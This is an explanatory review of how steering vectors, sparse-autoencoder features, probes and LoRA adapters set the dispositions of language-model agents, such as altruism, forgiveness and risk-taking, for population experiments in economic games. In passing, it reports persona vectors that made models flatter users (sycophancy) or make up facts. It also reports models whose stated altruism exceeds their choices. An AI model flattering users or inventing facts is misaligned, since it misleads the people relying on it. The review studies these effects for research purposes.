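# Steering vectors and fine-tuning as tools for building controlled populations of AI agents for experiments

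## Background: setting an agent's disposition and varying the population

A controlled population of AI agents is a group of agents, all running on the same language model, whose dispositions an experimenter has chosen. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as generosity or a liking for risk. The experimenter changes only how many agents have each disposition, and keeps the task, the rules and the underlying model fixed. The experimenter then measures what the group does as a whole, such as how much its members share or what price they reach when they trade in a market.

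A language model on its own only continues text. It becomes an agent when a program describes a situation to it, extracts a decision from its reply, carries out the decision and tells the model the result. In most economic experiments this loop is short. The model reads the rules of a game and writes a few sentences and a number, which the program records. A directed agent is an agent whose disposition or goal the experimenter has set on purpose. The base model is the unmodified model from which all the agents are made (elsewhere the term often means a model that has not yet been trained to hold a conversation).

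Some researchers build controlled populations of AI agents to learn how agents will treat each other once people let them negotiate and trade. Others want a cheap stand-in for human subjects. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, where they compare a steered agent to the genetically modified mouse that biologists use to study one gene or disease. They argue that a social scientist with a theory about risk aversion, for example, needs to raise or lower it and observe what follows, but an unmodified language model has no built-in way to do this. The problem is worse with people, because generous recruits will differ from selfish ones in many other ways. Two copies of a model differ only in what the experimenter changed and in the randomness of their word choices.

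### Where a disposition can enter

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Fan and colleagues used, has 80 layers. The lists at each layer are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights are the stored numbers that determine how each layer revises the lists, and they stay the same whatever the text.

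An experimenter can change a model's input text, its activations as it runs, or its weights. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) picture the model's possible behavior as a landscape in which a prompt moves the starting point, steering deflects the path, and fine-tuning reshapes the ground.

Prompting is an easy way to set an agent's disposition. The experimenter writes "you are a generous person" above the rules of the game, and this works on any model that accepts text. But prompting has two drawbacks for a controlled experiment. First, as Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) note in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, a token is either present or not, so there is no obvious way to ask for 40 percent more generosity. Second, the prompted agents no longer read the same text as the others, so the task changes slightly along with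 the disposition. If the agents talk to one another, a prompted agent can also repeat its instruction to the rest.

### Steering

Steering leaves the text alone. While the model writes, the experimenter's code adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. A positive α pushes the model toward the trait, a negative α pushes it away, and an α of zero leaves the base model unchanged.

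The vector comes from contrasting examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a behavior and the other showed its opposite. They ran each question through the model twice, once with each answer letter attached, recorded the activations at that letter, and subtracted. The vector is the average of the differences over all n questions:

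v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ is the activation on question i with the answer that shows the behavior and aᵢ⁻ the activation with the opposite answer.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If the generous examples average (3, 1) and the selfish ones average (1, 2), then v = (2, −1). If the model computes h = (0, 4) partway through a new sentence, the next layer receives (2, 3) with α = 1, (1, 3.5) with α = 0.5, and (−2, 5) with α = −1. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, each activation has 1,600 numbers.

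Subtraction removes whatever the two halves of a pair share, such as the topic of the question, but not other differences that go along with the trait. If the generous examples are also warmer in tone, or longer, some warmth or length ends up in v. The vector therefore depends heavily on the examples, and newer methods use more carefully prepared ones. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026), the model writes its own answers to one set of prompts meant to bring the trait out and another meant to suppress it. A second language model discards answers that are incoherent or do not fit their label. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of remaining answers.

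The usual explanation for why adding a vector to a model's activations can change its output coherently is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model encodes a concept such as sentiment or honesty as a direction in activation space, and that this direction stays roughly the same across texts. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker version, in which the structure only has to be approximately linear and stable enough for the intervention to work. This version seems safer, since nobody has shown that every trait an experimenter might name has its own direction.

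Steering strengths are not directly comparable between papers, because the size of the push is α times the length of v, and researchers scale v differently. Fan and colleagues shrink one of their steering directions to length one before multiplying, while Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, multiply the raw difference of means, so the same α can produce pushes of different sizes in the two studies. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that as the strength increases, the trait first grows and then fades, while the text becomes incoherent.

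Researchers working on image generators knew by 2016 that shifting a model's internal state in one direction could put a smile on a face. In 2022 a group extracted steering vectors from a language model, but each vector required a slow search. In August 2023 Turner and colleagues showed that simple subtraction was enough. Their method, activation addition, subtracted the activations on the word "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the result to the activations of GPT-2-XL and related models, which then continued a hateful sentence with affection. In October *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider field and set a standard of evidence for it. Under that standard, finding a direction that correlates with honesty proves little until shifting the model's activations along it changes the model's behavior. In December 2023 Panickssery and colleagues introduced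 contrastive activation addition, which was published at a conference in 2024. It used hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of a single pair, which had worked for only some behaviors. Since 2025 researchers have also had persona vectors, an automated pipeline in which a language model writes the contrasting material from a description of the trait.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on material the experimenter picks. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides current practice into training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Any of these can produce a directed agent. For example, an experimenter can train the model on a few thousand generous decisions, or have it play a game many times and reward it according to a formula for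 how much it should care about the other player.

Changing every weight is expensive, and each variant then takes up as much storage as the original. Most population experiments would be hopeless on those terms. The usual way out is the LoRA adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

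W₀ is one of the base model's weight matrices, say with d rows and d columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where the rank r is a small number. Their product BA has the same shape as W₀ but is determined by far fewer numbers. GPT-3, the largest model that Hu and colleagues adapted, has d = 12,288, so a full matrix holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model.

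The α in this formula is a constant that the experimenter fixes before training, and the training then adapts to it. It is a different quantity from steering strength, although the two share a symbol. Hu and colleagues remark that changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, and they did not tune it. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, trained some adapters with r = 16 and α = 32, and others with r = 32 and α = 64. The factor α/r is 2 in both cases, so the larger α is no reason to expect the second set to show twice as strong a personality. The experimenter sets steering strength after the vector exists, and can change it for every agent and every run.

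### What each method costs and allows

| | Prompt | Steering vector | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the text the model reads | the activations, while the model writes | the weights, before the experiment |
| Work per disposition | writing a sentence or two | contrasting examples, run through the model once | examples or rewards, and a training run |
| Undoing it | delete the text | stop adding the vector | detach the adapter |
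| Changing the strength | find other words | change one number | usually train again |
| Access needed | any model that takes text | the activations | the weights, or a provider that trains to order |

Both methods take little compute at the scale of these experiments. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with ten minutes on two processors to fine-tune the model on 1,000 examples. The difference grows when an experiment uses many dispositions at many strengths, because fine-tuning requires a separate adapter for each strength of a disposition, while one vector covers the whole range.

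*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) goes further and calls fine-tuning impractical for systems that must switch personas often, including simulation agents. This is fair for full fine-tuning but too strong for adapters. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies, because the adapted versions share one base model and each adapter takes only 35 megabytes. Swapping adapters only requires subtracting one from the weights and adding another. However, a single computation cannot easily serve several agents with different adapters if the experimenter has merged the adapters into the weights for speed.

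Access is the more serious constraint. Companies that sell a model through an online interface generally do not let customers read or change its activations, so outside researchers can prompt the strongest commercial models but cannot steer them. Steering experiments instead use models whose weights anyone can download. Sun and Zhang used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the 70-billion-parameter model that Fan and colleagues used is large for this literature.

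The methods may have more in common than the table suggests. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) takes up a result that the effects of prompting, steering and adapter training can all be written as small corrections to the weights, of the same low-rank kind as BA. On this view, a prompt is a form of steering in which the model computes the push from the words and adjusts it to the context, whereas a steering vector applies the same push every time. This would help explain why prompting remains hard to beat. Prompting did best overall in the comparison by *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), although results vary with the trait and with how carefully the prompt is written. For population experiments, steering is useful less for its power than because the experimenter can adjust its strength while every agent reads the same words.

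### Population composition

Population composition is the number of agents of each disposition in a group. In the simplest design, k of the N agents carry a modification and the other N − k are plain copies of the base model. The experimenter runs the group at several values of k and records an outcome Y(k).

Suppose ten agents decide in every round whether to share a resource or keep it. The modified agents are steered with a generosity vector and always share. A base-model agent on its own always keeps the resource. Y(k) is the number of agents that share in the last round. The base-model agents might ignore what the others do, or each might start to share once it has seen at least four others share in the previous round.

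| Modified agents, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(k) if the others ignore company | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Y(k) if the others follow four sharers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The effect is proportional in the upper row, where each modified agent adds one sharer. The lower row has a threshold at the fourth modified agent, which adds seven sharers, while the fifth adds none.

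Testing the agents one at a time gives the same data in both cases, since a modified agent shares and a base-model agent keeps. The cases differ in how base-model agents respond to others, which a solitary test can't show. Comparing a group of ten base-model agents with a group of ten modified ones doesn't help either, because sharing rises from zero to ten in both cases, exactly one extra sharer per modified agent. Among the groups, only those with four to nine modified agents distinguish the two cases. An experimenter could also show a single base-model agent a made-up record in which four others shared, and see it switch, but would first have to suspect that the number of sharers matters and know roughly how many it takes.

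Suppose each modified agent shares with probability 0.9 in the first round and sticks to that choice. In the threshold case with k = 4, all four share in about 66 percent of runs (0.9⁴), and the whole group follows. In the other runs, three or fewer share and the number stays there. The average over many runs is about 7.5 sharers, but every run ends with either all ten agents sharing or at most three, so the spread of outcomes matters as well as the mean. The run is also the unit to count, because the six base-model agents in a group switch together or not at all. Treating them as six independent observations would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

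Steering also lets an experimenter vary the strength of each agent's disposition. Five agents steered toward generosity at full strength and ten at half strength have, in a sense, the same total generosity, but there is no reason to assume that the two groups behave alike.

### Two games and the manipulation check

Many of the experiments use games that economists had long run with human subjects. In the Dictator Game, one player receives a sum of money ($100 in Sun and Zhang's version) and decides how much to give to another player. The other player makes no decision, so the first player has no reason to give out of fear of a refusal or hope of getting something in return.

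In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each player serves one year in prison if both cooperate and three if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the cooperator serves five years. Each player serves less time by defecting, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both cooperate than if both defect.

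The Dictator Game needs only one agent, so it suits testing whether a modification worked. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two agents, the smallest possible group (N = 2), and the effect of adding a cooperator already depends on whether the other agent cooperates. If each agent always cooperates or always defects, and k is the number of cooperators, the total prison time is six years at k = 0, five at k = 1 and two at k = 2. The first cooperator reduces the total by one year but serves five years instead of three, while the second reduces it by three years.

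A manipulation check is a test, separate from the main outcome, of whether the intended disposition was produced. Psychologists who show people a sad film before an experiment commonly ask them afterwards how sad they feel. Experiments with directed agents need such a check at least as much. If Y(k) stays flat, the disposition may not affect the group, or the vector may have failed to make any agent generous. If Y(k) changes, the cause may be generosity, or strong steering may have left the agents unable to follow the rules. Y(k) alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. It would be circular to take cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as proof that the agents are agreeable and then report that agreeable agents cooperate.

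A check on a steered agent's disposition has to measure what the agent does. Measuring how far the activations point along v is useful for prompted agents, but for steered ones it is uninformative at the layer of the intervention, because adding αv raises that measure by α times the squared length of v whether or not behavior changes. Krabbe and Shi gave the dialogues of their fine-tuned agents to three other language models, which had to infer the intended personality from the text. Sun and Zhang had a language model rate each answer for altruism and also recorded the amount of money given. Recording both was useful because the ratings and the choices did not always change together.

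## An altruism vector tested in six economic games

Sun and Zhang built their altruism vector with the procedure from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). In this procedure, a language model uses a short description of the trait to write pairs of opposing instructions, questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring guide for a judge (another language model that grades the answers).

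For the trait "evil", one question asks what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. The model under study answers it when instructed to be malicious and again when instructed to be kind. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, rebuilt the procedure for school exam questions, with 20 questions per trait and five phrasings of each instruction. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and Wu and Henriksson discarded answers that scored below 50 on either. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer. The persona vector is the mean for answers that show the trait minus the mean for answers that show its opposite. Panickssery and colleagues had read the activations at a single answer letter. Averaging over a whole written answer captures much more of its tone and vocabulary, as well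 as what it recommends.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the direction causes the trait by adding the vector while the model wrote. With the evil vector the model wrote about unethical acts, with the sycophancy vector it flattered the user, and with the hallucination vector it made up facts. They also subtracted vectors from models that had picked up a bad trait in fine-tuning, which reduced the trait but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge.

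Any large enough steering vector will change what a model writes, so a causal test also needs a control vector. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used two in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. One was a random direction of the same length. The other was computed from the same answers as the real vector, but with the "trait" and "opposite" labels reassigned at random. Across evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor, the real vectors moved the judge's trait score three to ten times as much as either control, and the controls stayed near zero. The shuffled-label vector is the more convincing control because it differs from the real one only in its labels.

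Chen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations along these vectors. The size of the shift correlates strongly with how much the corresponding trait changes, whether or not the change was intended. An experimenter who fine-tunes an agent to be generous could therefore use a sycophancy vector to check whether the training also made it sycophantic.

### Building the vector

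Sun and Zhang worked with Qwen 2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. They described altruistic responses as emphasizing benefits to others, often through personal sacrifice, with nothing expected in return. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering. Sun and Zhang gave the model each dilemma with five altruistic and five non-altruistic prefixes, for 500 prompts in total. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for altruism, and a pair was kept only if the answer under the altruistic prefix scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. Sun and Zhang ran the remaining answers back through the model, averaged the activations over each answer, and took the mean difference between the altruistic and non-altruistic answers at every layer. They used layer 20, where steering had stable and interpretable effects.

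The prefixes determine what the vector contains. All ten are instructions about what to emphasize, recommend or advocate in writing, and none has the model make a choice with money at stake. The non-altruistic prefixes are also rather mild. They recommend protecting one's own time and resources, and one calls for answers framed around "reciprocity and fair exchange". So the vector points from prudent advice to self-sacrificing advice. The games test whether it also points from selfish decisions to generous ones.

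In each game the model plays Agent 1, makes one decision and briefly justifies it. A generous-looking decision can have motives other than generosity in every game except the first.

| Game | What Agent 1 decides | Possible motive other than altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | how much of $100 to give | none |
| Ultimatum | how much of $100 to offer; if Agent 2 refuses, both get nothing | fear of a refusal |
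| Trust | how much of $100 to send; the amount triples, and Agent 2 decides how much to return | hope of a return |
| Overfishing | how many fish to take, up to 100; the stock collapses if the two agents take more than 100 together | fear of a collapse |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate or defect | the appeal of the word "cooperate" |
| Apology | how much to pay Agent 2, who lost $100 through Agent 1's fault | a debt |

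Before steering the model, Sun and Zhang checked whether the vector could detect altruism that came from a prompt. For each game, they sampled 50 responses with each of the five altruistic and five non-altruistic prefixes, and 50 with no prefix. The altruistic prefixes raised both the judge's ratings and the projection, which measures how far the activations point along the vector. The non-altruistic prefixes made little difference compared with no prefix. Either the model already behaved selfishly by default, or the vector does not measure selfishness.

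### Steering toward altruism

Sun and Zhang then removed the prefixes and varied the steering strength from −5 to 5. In the Dictator Game, the unsteered model gave away $15 on average, and at a strength of 3 it gave as much as $55. Positive steering also raised offers in the Ultimatum Game and payments in the Apology Game. The judge's ratings climbed fastest between strengths of 0 and 3, especially in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent has only two actions to choose from.

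Human dictators give about 28 percent on average, according to a review cited in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026). Sun and Zhang's vector moved the agent from about half that average to about twice it. But the agent's starting point depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar task to Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size, and it gave away 46.4 percent without steering. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) also notes that slight changes in a prompt can significantly affect a model's choices. A steering strength that makes one base model generous may therefore have a quite different effect on another.

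The model's justifications changed along with its gifts. In the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at a strength of −3, 0.2 times at zero and 0.02 times at 3. "Kind" rose from 0 times per response at −3 to 1.1 at 3. At extreme strengths, the responses became more alike, the stated reasoning did not always match the final choice, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so Sun and Zhang rely mostly on strengths between −3 and 3.

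### Steering away from altruism

Negative steering worked badly. It made the agent slightly more self-interested down to a strength of −2, but below that, the agent's offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games rose again. An experimenter who set the strength to −4 to create a population of very selfish agents would have ended up with agents more generous than at −2.

The weak effect is not very surprising, because an agent that gives $15 can cut its gift by at most $15 but can raise it by $85. Chen and colleagues had also found that steering toward a trait generally works better than steering away from it. However, the limited room to cut gifts cannot explain why the offers rose.

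Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so that moving away from one does not lead to the other. Their prefixes make this plausible, because if the training material contrasts altruism with caution and fair exchange, steering strongly away from altruism might well produce an even split. An experimenter could test this guess by rebuilding the vector with openly selfish prefixes.

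Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, examined models whose later layers produce a surge toward cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that the asymmetry arises because a positive push amplifies this process, while a negative push can only suppress it. Their own results fit this explanation poorly, because the negative push had the larger effect when they steered Llama-3-8B. A strength of −5 raised the probability of defecting from 0.61 to 0.995, while a strength of +5 raised the probability of cooperating only from 0.39 to 0.51. The mechanism also depends on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", which are not the choices in a Dictator Game.

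Steering could also raise gifts by damaging the model's reasoning. Wu and Henriksson steered three models toward and away from seven traits and had a separate judge grade their exam answers. In the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, steering away from each of the seven traits lowered the quality of the answers, and so did steering toward many of them. The researchers conclude that the vectors often act as a disturbance. In the Dictator Game, a disturbance would look like generosity. An agent that picked a number from 0 to 100 at random would give $50 on average, so disrupting a reasoned choice of $15 tends to raise the gift. Steering with random or shuffled vectors of the same length would show how much of the rise comes from this disruption.

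The asymmetry is not general, since Zhang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B in both directions. They gave the model two versions of the Dictator Game that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish", and compared its activations. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many features, each of which often corresponds to something recognizable. They built the steering vector from features that differed consistently between the two versions. Positive steering moved gifts toward an even split, and negative steering moved them toward zero. The same vector also worked in a Trust Game, where average investment was 16.4 percent without steering, 43.2 percent at a strength of 1 and 2.8 percent at −1. Investment therefore dropped clearly despite a low starting point, similar to the one in Sun and Zhang's Dictator Game.

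The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters. Zhang and colleagues used another model, steered at many layers, and computed gifts from next-token probabilities, so their agents wrote no reasoning that could become incoherent. Their contrast also came from an agent about to divide money, and its negative side was explicitly selfish. That seems the safer choice for anyone who needs selfish agents. As a check, they applied the same vector to three arithmetic puzzles that involve no other person. The answers barely changed, so the vector does not simply make the model name larger or smaller numbers.

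### Sounding generous and acting generously

In the Apology Game, the judge's altruism ratings tripled as the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, while the amount the agent paid rose by only half. This alone is weak evidence of a gap between the ratings and the payments, because the judge's scale has no fixed unit, the payment has a ceiling, and a strength of 5 is in the range where the text degrades.

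The forgiveness experiment is harder to dismiss. Sun and Zhang repeated the procedure for forgiveness, described as giving second chances and restoring trust after a wrong. They tested the vector in eight scenarios, at strengths from −3 to 3. In some scenarios, Agent 2 had kept everything in an earlier Trust Game, with or without an apology. In others, Agent 2 had defected in earlier rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, or the steered agent had to choose between partners with good and bad records. Positive steering raised the forgiveness ratings in every game, but in the Trust Games, the partner-choice game and a game about punishment, the agent's decisions became less forgiving as the strength increased.

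The Trust Game responses show how this happened. Without steering, the model tended to express sympathy for Agent 2's difficulties and mention what it could gain by investing. With strong steering toward forgiveness, it wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent around $30 as a measured sign of trust. The judge rated this language as highly forgiving, but the agent sent less money than it did without steering.

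Sending little money may be compatible with forgiveness, since a person can bear no grudge against someone who once kept everything and still not want to lend them $100. That explanation doesn't apply to the punishment game, in which Agent 2 has taken $15 more than its share from a common pool and Agent 1 may pay $5 to make it lose $15. Agent 1 gets nothing back for the $5, so a more forgiving agent should punish less, but Sun and Zhang found the opposite.

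In hindsight, the prefixes partly explain this. They are instructions to encourage reconciliation and advocate second chances, so the vector captures how a forgiving adviser writes. Work by Zhang and colleagues on the internals of Llama-3.1-8B also suggests a separation between tone and decision. Among the features they identified, those that promote words such as "split", "equal" and "zero" substantially affected gifts, while those that promote emotional words such as "sad" or "fun" had little effect.

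In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model chooses an action by outputting a word, so a change in tone can look like a change in behavior. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had three larger models play against copies of themselves. When the options were "Cooperate" and "Defect", the models cooperated in roughly 90 to 100 percent of rounds, even with rescaled payoffs. When the options were renamed "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 percent. A vector that only makes friendly words more likely could therefore raise cooperation without increasing concern for the other player. Neutral labels would be a sensible default for testing an altruism vector.

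Unsteered models also describe themselves inaccurately. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models rate their own altruism and then choose between helping themselves and helping others. The self-ratings averaged 77.5 percent of the scale, while the models made the altruistic choice 65.6 percent of the time. These percentages measure different things, so the correlation between them across models is more informative than the 12-point gap. Models that rated themselves higher were only somewhat more likely to choose altruistically (r = 0.36), and with 24 models this could be chance. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) similarly found that personas assigned by prompt showed up clearly in models' self-reports but mostly not in their behavior.

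A manipulation check based on words alone can therefore mislead. Suppose an experimenter adds "forgiving" agents to a group, confirms with a judge that they sound forgiving, and then sees cooperation fall. If the agents behaved like those in the punishment game, the group would have become more punitive, and the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that forgiveness invites exploitation. The check should also include a decision with as few rival explanations as possible, such as a Dictator gift for altruism or costly punishment for forgiveness.

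### What the agent expects of others

Most of the six games mix an agent's own disposition with its expectation of the other player. The Trust Game shows this most clearly. Suppose an agent expects to get back a fraction r of the tripled money, and values each dollar that the other player ends up with at w dollars of its own. For every dollar it sends, it loses one dollar, expects 3r back, and leaves the other player with 3(1 − r). Its net gain per dollar sent is

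g = 3r − 1 + 3w(1 − r)

A selfish agent that expects half the money back (w = 0, r = 0.5) and an altruistic agent that expects nothing back (w = 0.5, r = 0) both have a gain of 0.5, so both send everything. Once their partners start keeping the money and the agents adjust their expectations, the selfish agent stops sending but the altruistic one continues. In a population experiment, this difference could determine whether trade survives a few such partners.

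Human data suggest the same. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, gave a language model numerical profiles, such as altruism 2 out of 5 and risk aversion 4 out of 5, and looked for the profiles whose choices best matched 119,147 decisions by people in ten game roles. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough for a close match. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not reveal people's motives, but it does show that a model can closely match human behavior in these games without a separate setting for altruism.

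Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for the model's expectations of others. The prefixes for expected altruism told the model to assume either that other people are generous or that they are self-interested. The games were changed to match, so in the Dictator Game the model predicted how much Agent 2 would give it instead of deciding how much to give. The expectation vectors moved these predictions further, and more consistently in the intended direction, than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did. Sun and Zhang conclude that the model represents its own behavior and its expectations of others in partly distinct ways.

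If that holds up, an experimenter could create generous agents that expect selfishness and selfish agents that expect generosity, then test which property keeps a group cooperating. Expectations do seem to affect what agents do. In *TriEx* (2026), language models played poker while keeping explicit beliefs about their opponents, and altering those beliefs changed their decisions. However, Sun and Zhang's comparison covers only predictions. Independent control also requires that the expectation vector not change how much an agent gives in the Dictator Game, because the recipient there has no decision to predict. Without that test, an experimenter can't rule out that a vector for "others are generous" also makes the agent itself more generous.

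### The judge and the setting

GPT-4.1-mini selected the answers used to build the vector, rated the steered responses, and extracted the decisions from them. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that this may be circular. If GPT-4.1-mini rates warm language as altruistic, it will select warm answers, the vector will point toward warmth, and the steered responses will then be rated as more altruistic. The dollar amounts are better evidence that the altruism vector worked, because reading a number from a response takes little judgment.

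The judge has some independent support. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues validated it against human ratings, and that a second judge model gave similar curves for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that two human raters each agreed with it in 91 percent of comparisons. But each comparison paired an answer the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70, so the figure is little evidence of its accuracy on close calls. These checks did not cover altruism or forgiveness, the traits where the problems arose.

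Sun and Zhang tested one model of one size, and the contrast with Llama-3.1-8B is a good reason not to assume that their numbers apply to other models. All their games are one-shot and anonymous. The forgiveness scenarios include a history, but the experimenters wrote it, and no second agent responds to what the steered agent does. The results therefore concern individual agents, and Sun and Zhang name repeated games between agents as the natural next step.

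## Setting a disposition's strength and separating it from others

The altruism vector raised gifts in the Dictator Game, but a population experiment needs more than a shift in the intended direction. The experimenter must be able to set the trait's strength, so that one group can contain mildly cautious agents and another very cautious ones. The trait must also be one that steering can produce. Finally, steering should leave other traits unchanged, because otherwise an effect attributed to caution may be due to politeness or confusion.

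### Setting the strength

Fan and colleagues tested how finely an experimenter can adjust an agent's attitude to risk. Forty agents running on Llama-3.3-70B chose between 50 tokens (the game's currency) for certain and a 50 percent chance of n tokens, for values of n from 10 to 180. They measured the switching point, the n at which half of the agents take the gamble. The gamble pays n/2 on average, so an agent that considers only the average payoff switches at n = 100. Risk-averse agents switch at a higher n, and risk-seeking agents at a lower one.

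There is a limit to how early an agent can switch and still be showing a taste for risk. Economists often suppose that x tokens are worth xˢ to a person. That person is indifferent when half of nˢ equals 50ˢ, so the switching point is

n = 50 × 2^(1/s)

The switching point is 100 when s is 1, 200 when s is 0.5, and about 71 when s is 2. As s grows, the switching point approaches 50 but never goes below it. An agent that takes the gamble at n = 20 ends up with fewer than 50 tokens whether it wins or loses, so it is not seeking risk in any ordinary sense.

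Besides prompts, Fan and colleagues used steering directions from a sparse autoencoder and from a linear probe. The autoencoder, the kind of network that Zhang and colleagues used for their altruism vector, rewrites each activation as a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. It came from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had 65,536 features for layer 50. While the agents read the lottery, the two most active features concerned comparing probabilities and choosing between options. To steer, the experimenter edits the list before the rebuilding step:

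z = f_enc(h),  z′ = z + αeᵢ,  h′ = f_dec(z′)

Here f_enc turns the activation h into the list z, eᵢ has a one at feature i and zeros elsewhere, and f_dec turns the edited list back into an activation.

Fan and colleagues raised two features at once, which a language model had labeled "Willing to take risks or make sacrifices for a goal" and "Executing potentially risky operations that require caution". The second label suggests carefulness as much as daring. A label is a guess about when a feature is active, so the experimenter still has to test what raising the feature does.

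A linear probe is simpler. It is a classifier that computes one score from an activation:

score = w · h + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for one class of examples and low for the other. The direction of w then serves as a steering vector. Unlike the difference between averages that Sun and Zhang used, a probe takes into account how widely the activations scatter around the two averages. Fan and colleagues ran the unsteered model through many lotteries and labeled each activation by whether the model took the gamble. Their probe at layer 48 correctly classified 82 percent of held-out trials from the preference games.

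| Treatment | Switching point |
|---|---|
| None | about 125 |
| Prompt: "barely" risk-taking | no change |
| Prompt: "slightly" risk-taking | 20–25 |
| Autoencoder features, moderate strength | about 75 |
| Autoencoder features, higher strength | 65–70 |
| Probe, strength chosen for each target | 30 to 200 |
| *Self-hosted copy of the model:* none | about 100 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | about 140 |
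| Examples with reasoning, 0 to 100 percent of them risky | 97–101 |

The simple prompts had an all-or-nothing effect. One adverb did nothing and another sent the agents below 50, where they accepted gambles that could only lose them tokens. This looks more like playing the part of a gambler than like a preference. The autoencoder features gave intermediate values that stayed in the meaningful range, and the share of agents choosing the gamble rose gradually with n. The forty agents are forty runs of the same agent with different random choices, so the gradual curve means that each run takes the gamble with some intermediate probability, not that some agents are bolder than others.

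With the probe, Fan and colleagues could hit a chosen switching point to within about 2 tokens on average. Part of this accuracy is expected, because they searched for the steering strength that produced each target in the same game. But the search could only succeed because the model responded to steering in an orderly way, as did a smaller model, Qwen-2-7B.

Persona prompts are a weak baseline, so Fan and colleagues also tried stronger prompts. They used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before it answers, and few-shot prompting, which here put six worked examples before the task. The share of examples that take the gamble can be adjusted somewhat like steering strength. In the lottery, changing this share had no effect, and chain-of-thought prompting alone made the agents more cautious.

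Steering had a clear advantage only for risk, and prompts did better in the Ultimatum Game and on creativity. In the Ultimatum Game, agents accepted or rejected another player's offer of a share of 100 tokens. As the share of prompt examples that showed acceptance rose from none to all, the smallest offer that half of the agents accepted fell from about 40 tokens to about 10. The prompts therefore gave graded control and reached lower thresholds than the probe, which covered 30 to 60 tokens. For creativity, five language models graded lists of uses for a brick on a ten-point scale. Asking the agent to reason first raised the average grade by 1.52 points, while raising three creativity features lowered it by 0.23.

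It is less certain that the probe found risk-taking. The unsteered model takes the gamble mostly when n is large, so "took the gamble" and "saw a large n" are nearly the same label. The probe could have learned to detect large rewards, and steering along it might make every gamble look better to the agent without changing its attitude to risk. A change in risk attitude and a change in how large the reward seems would give the same curve in this lottery, but they could give different results in a game with losses, or in one with a fixed prize and changing odds.

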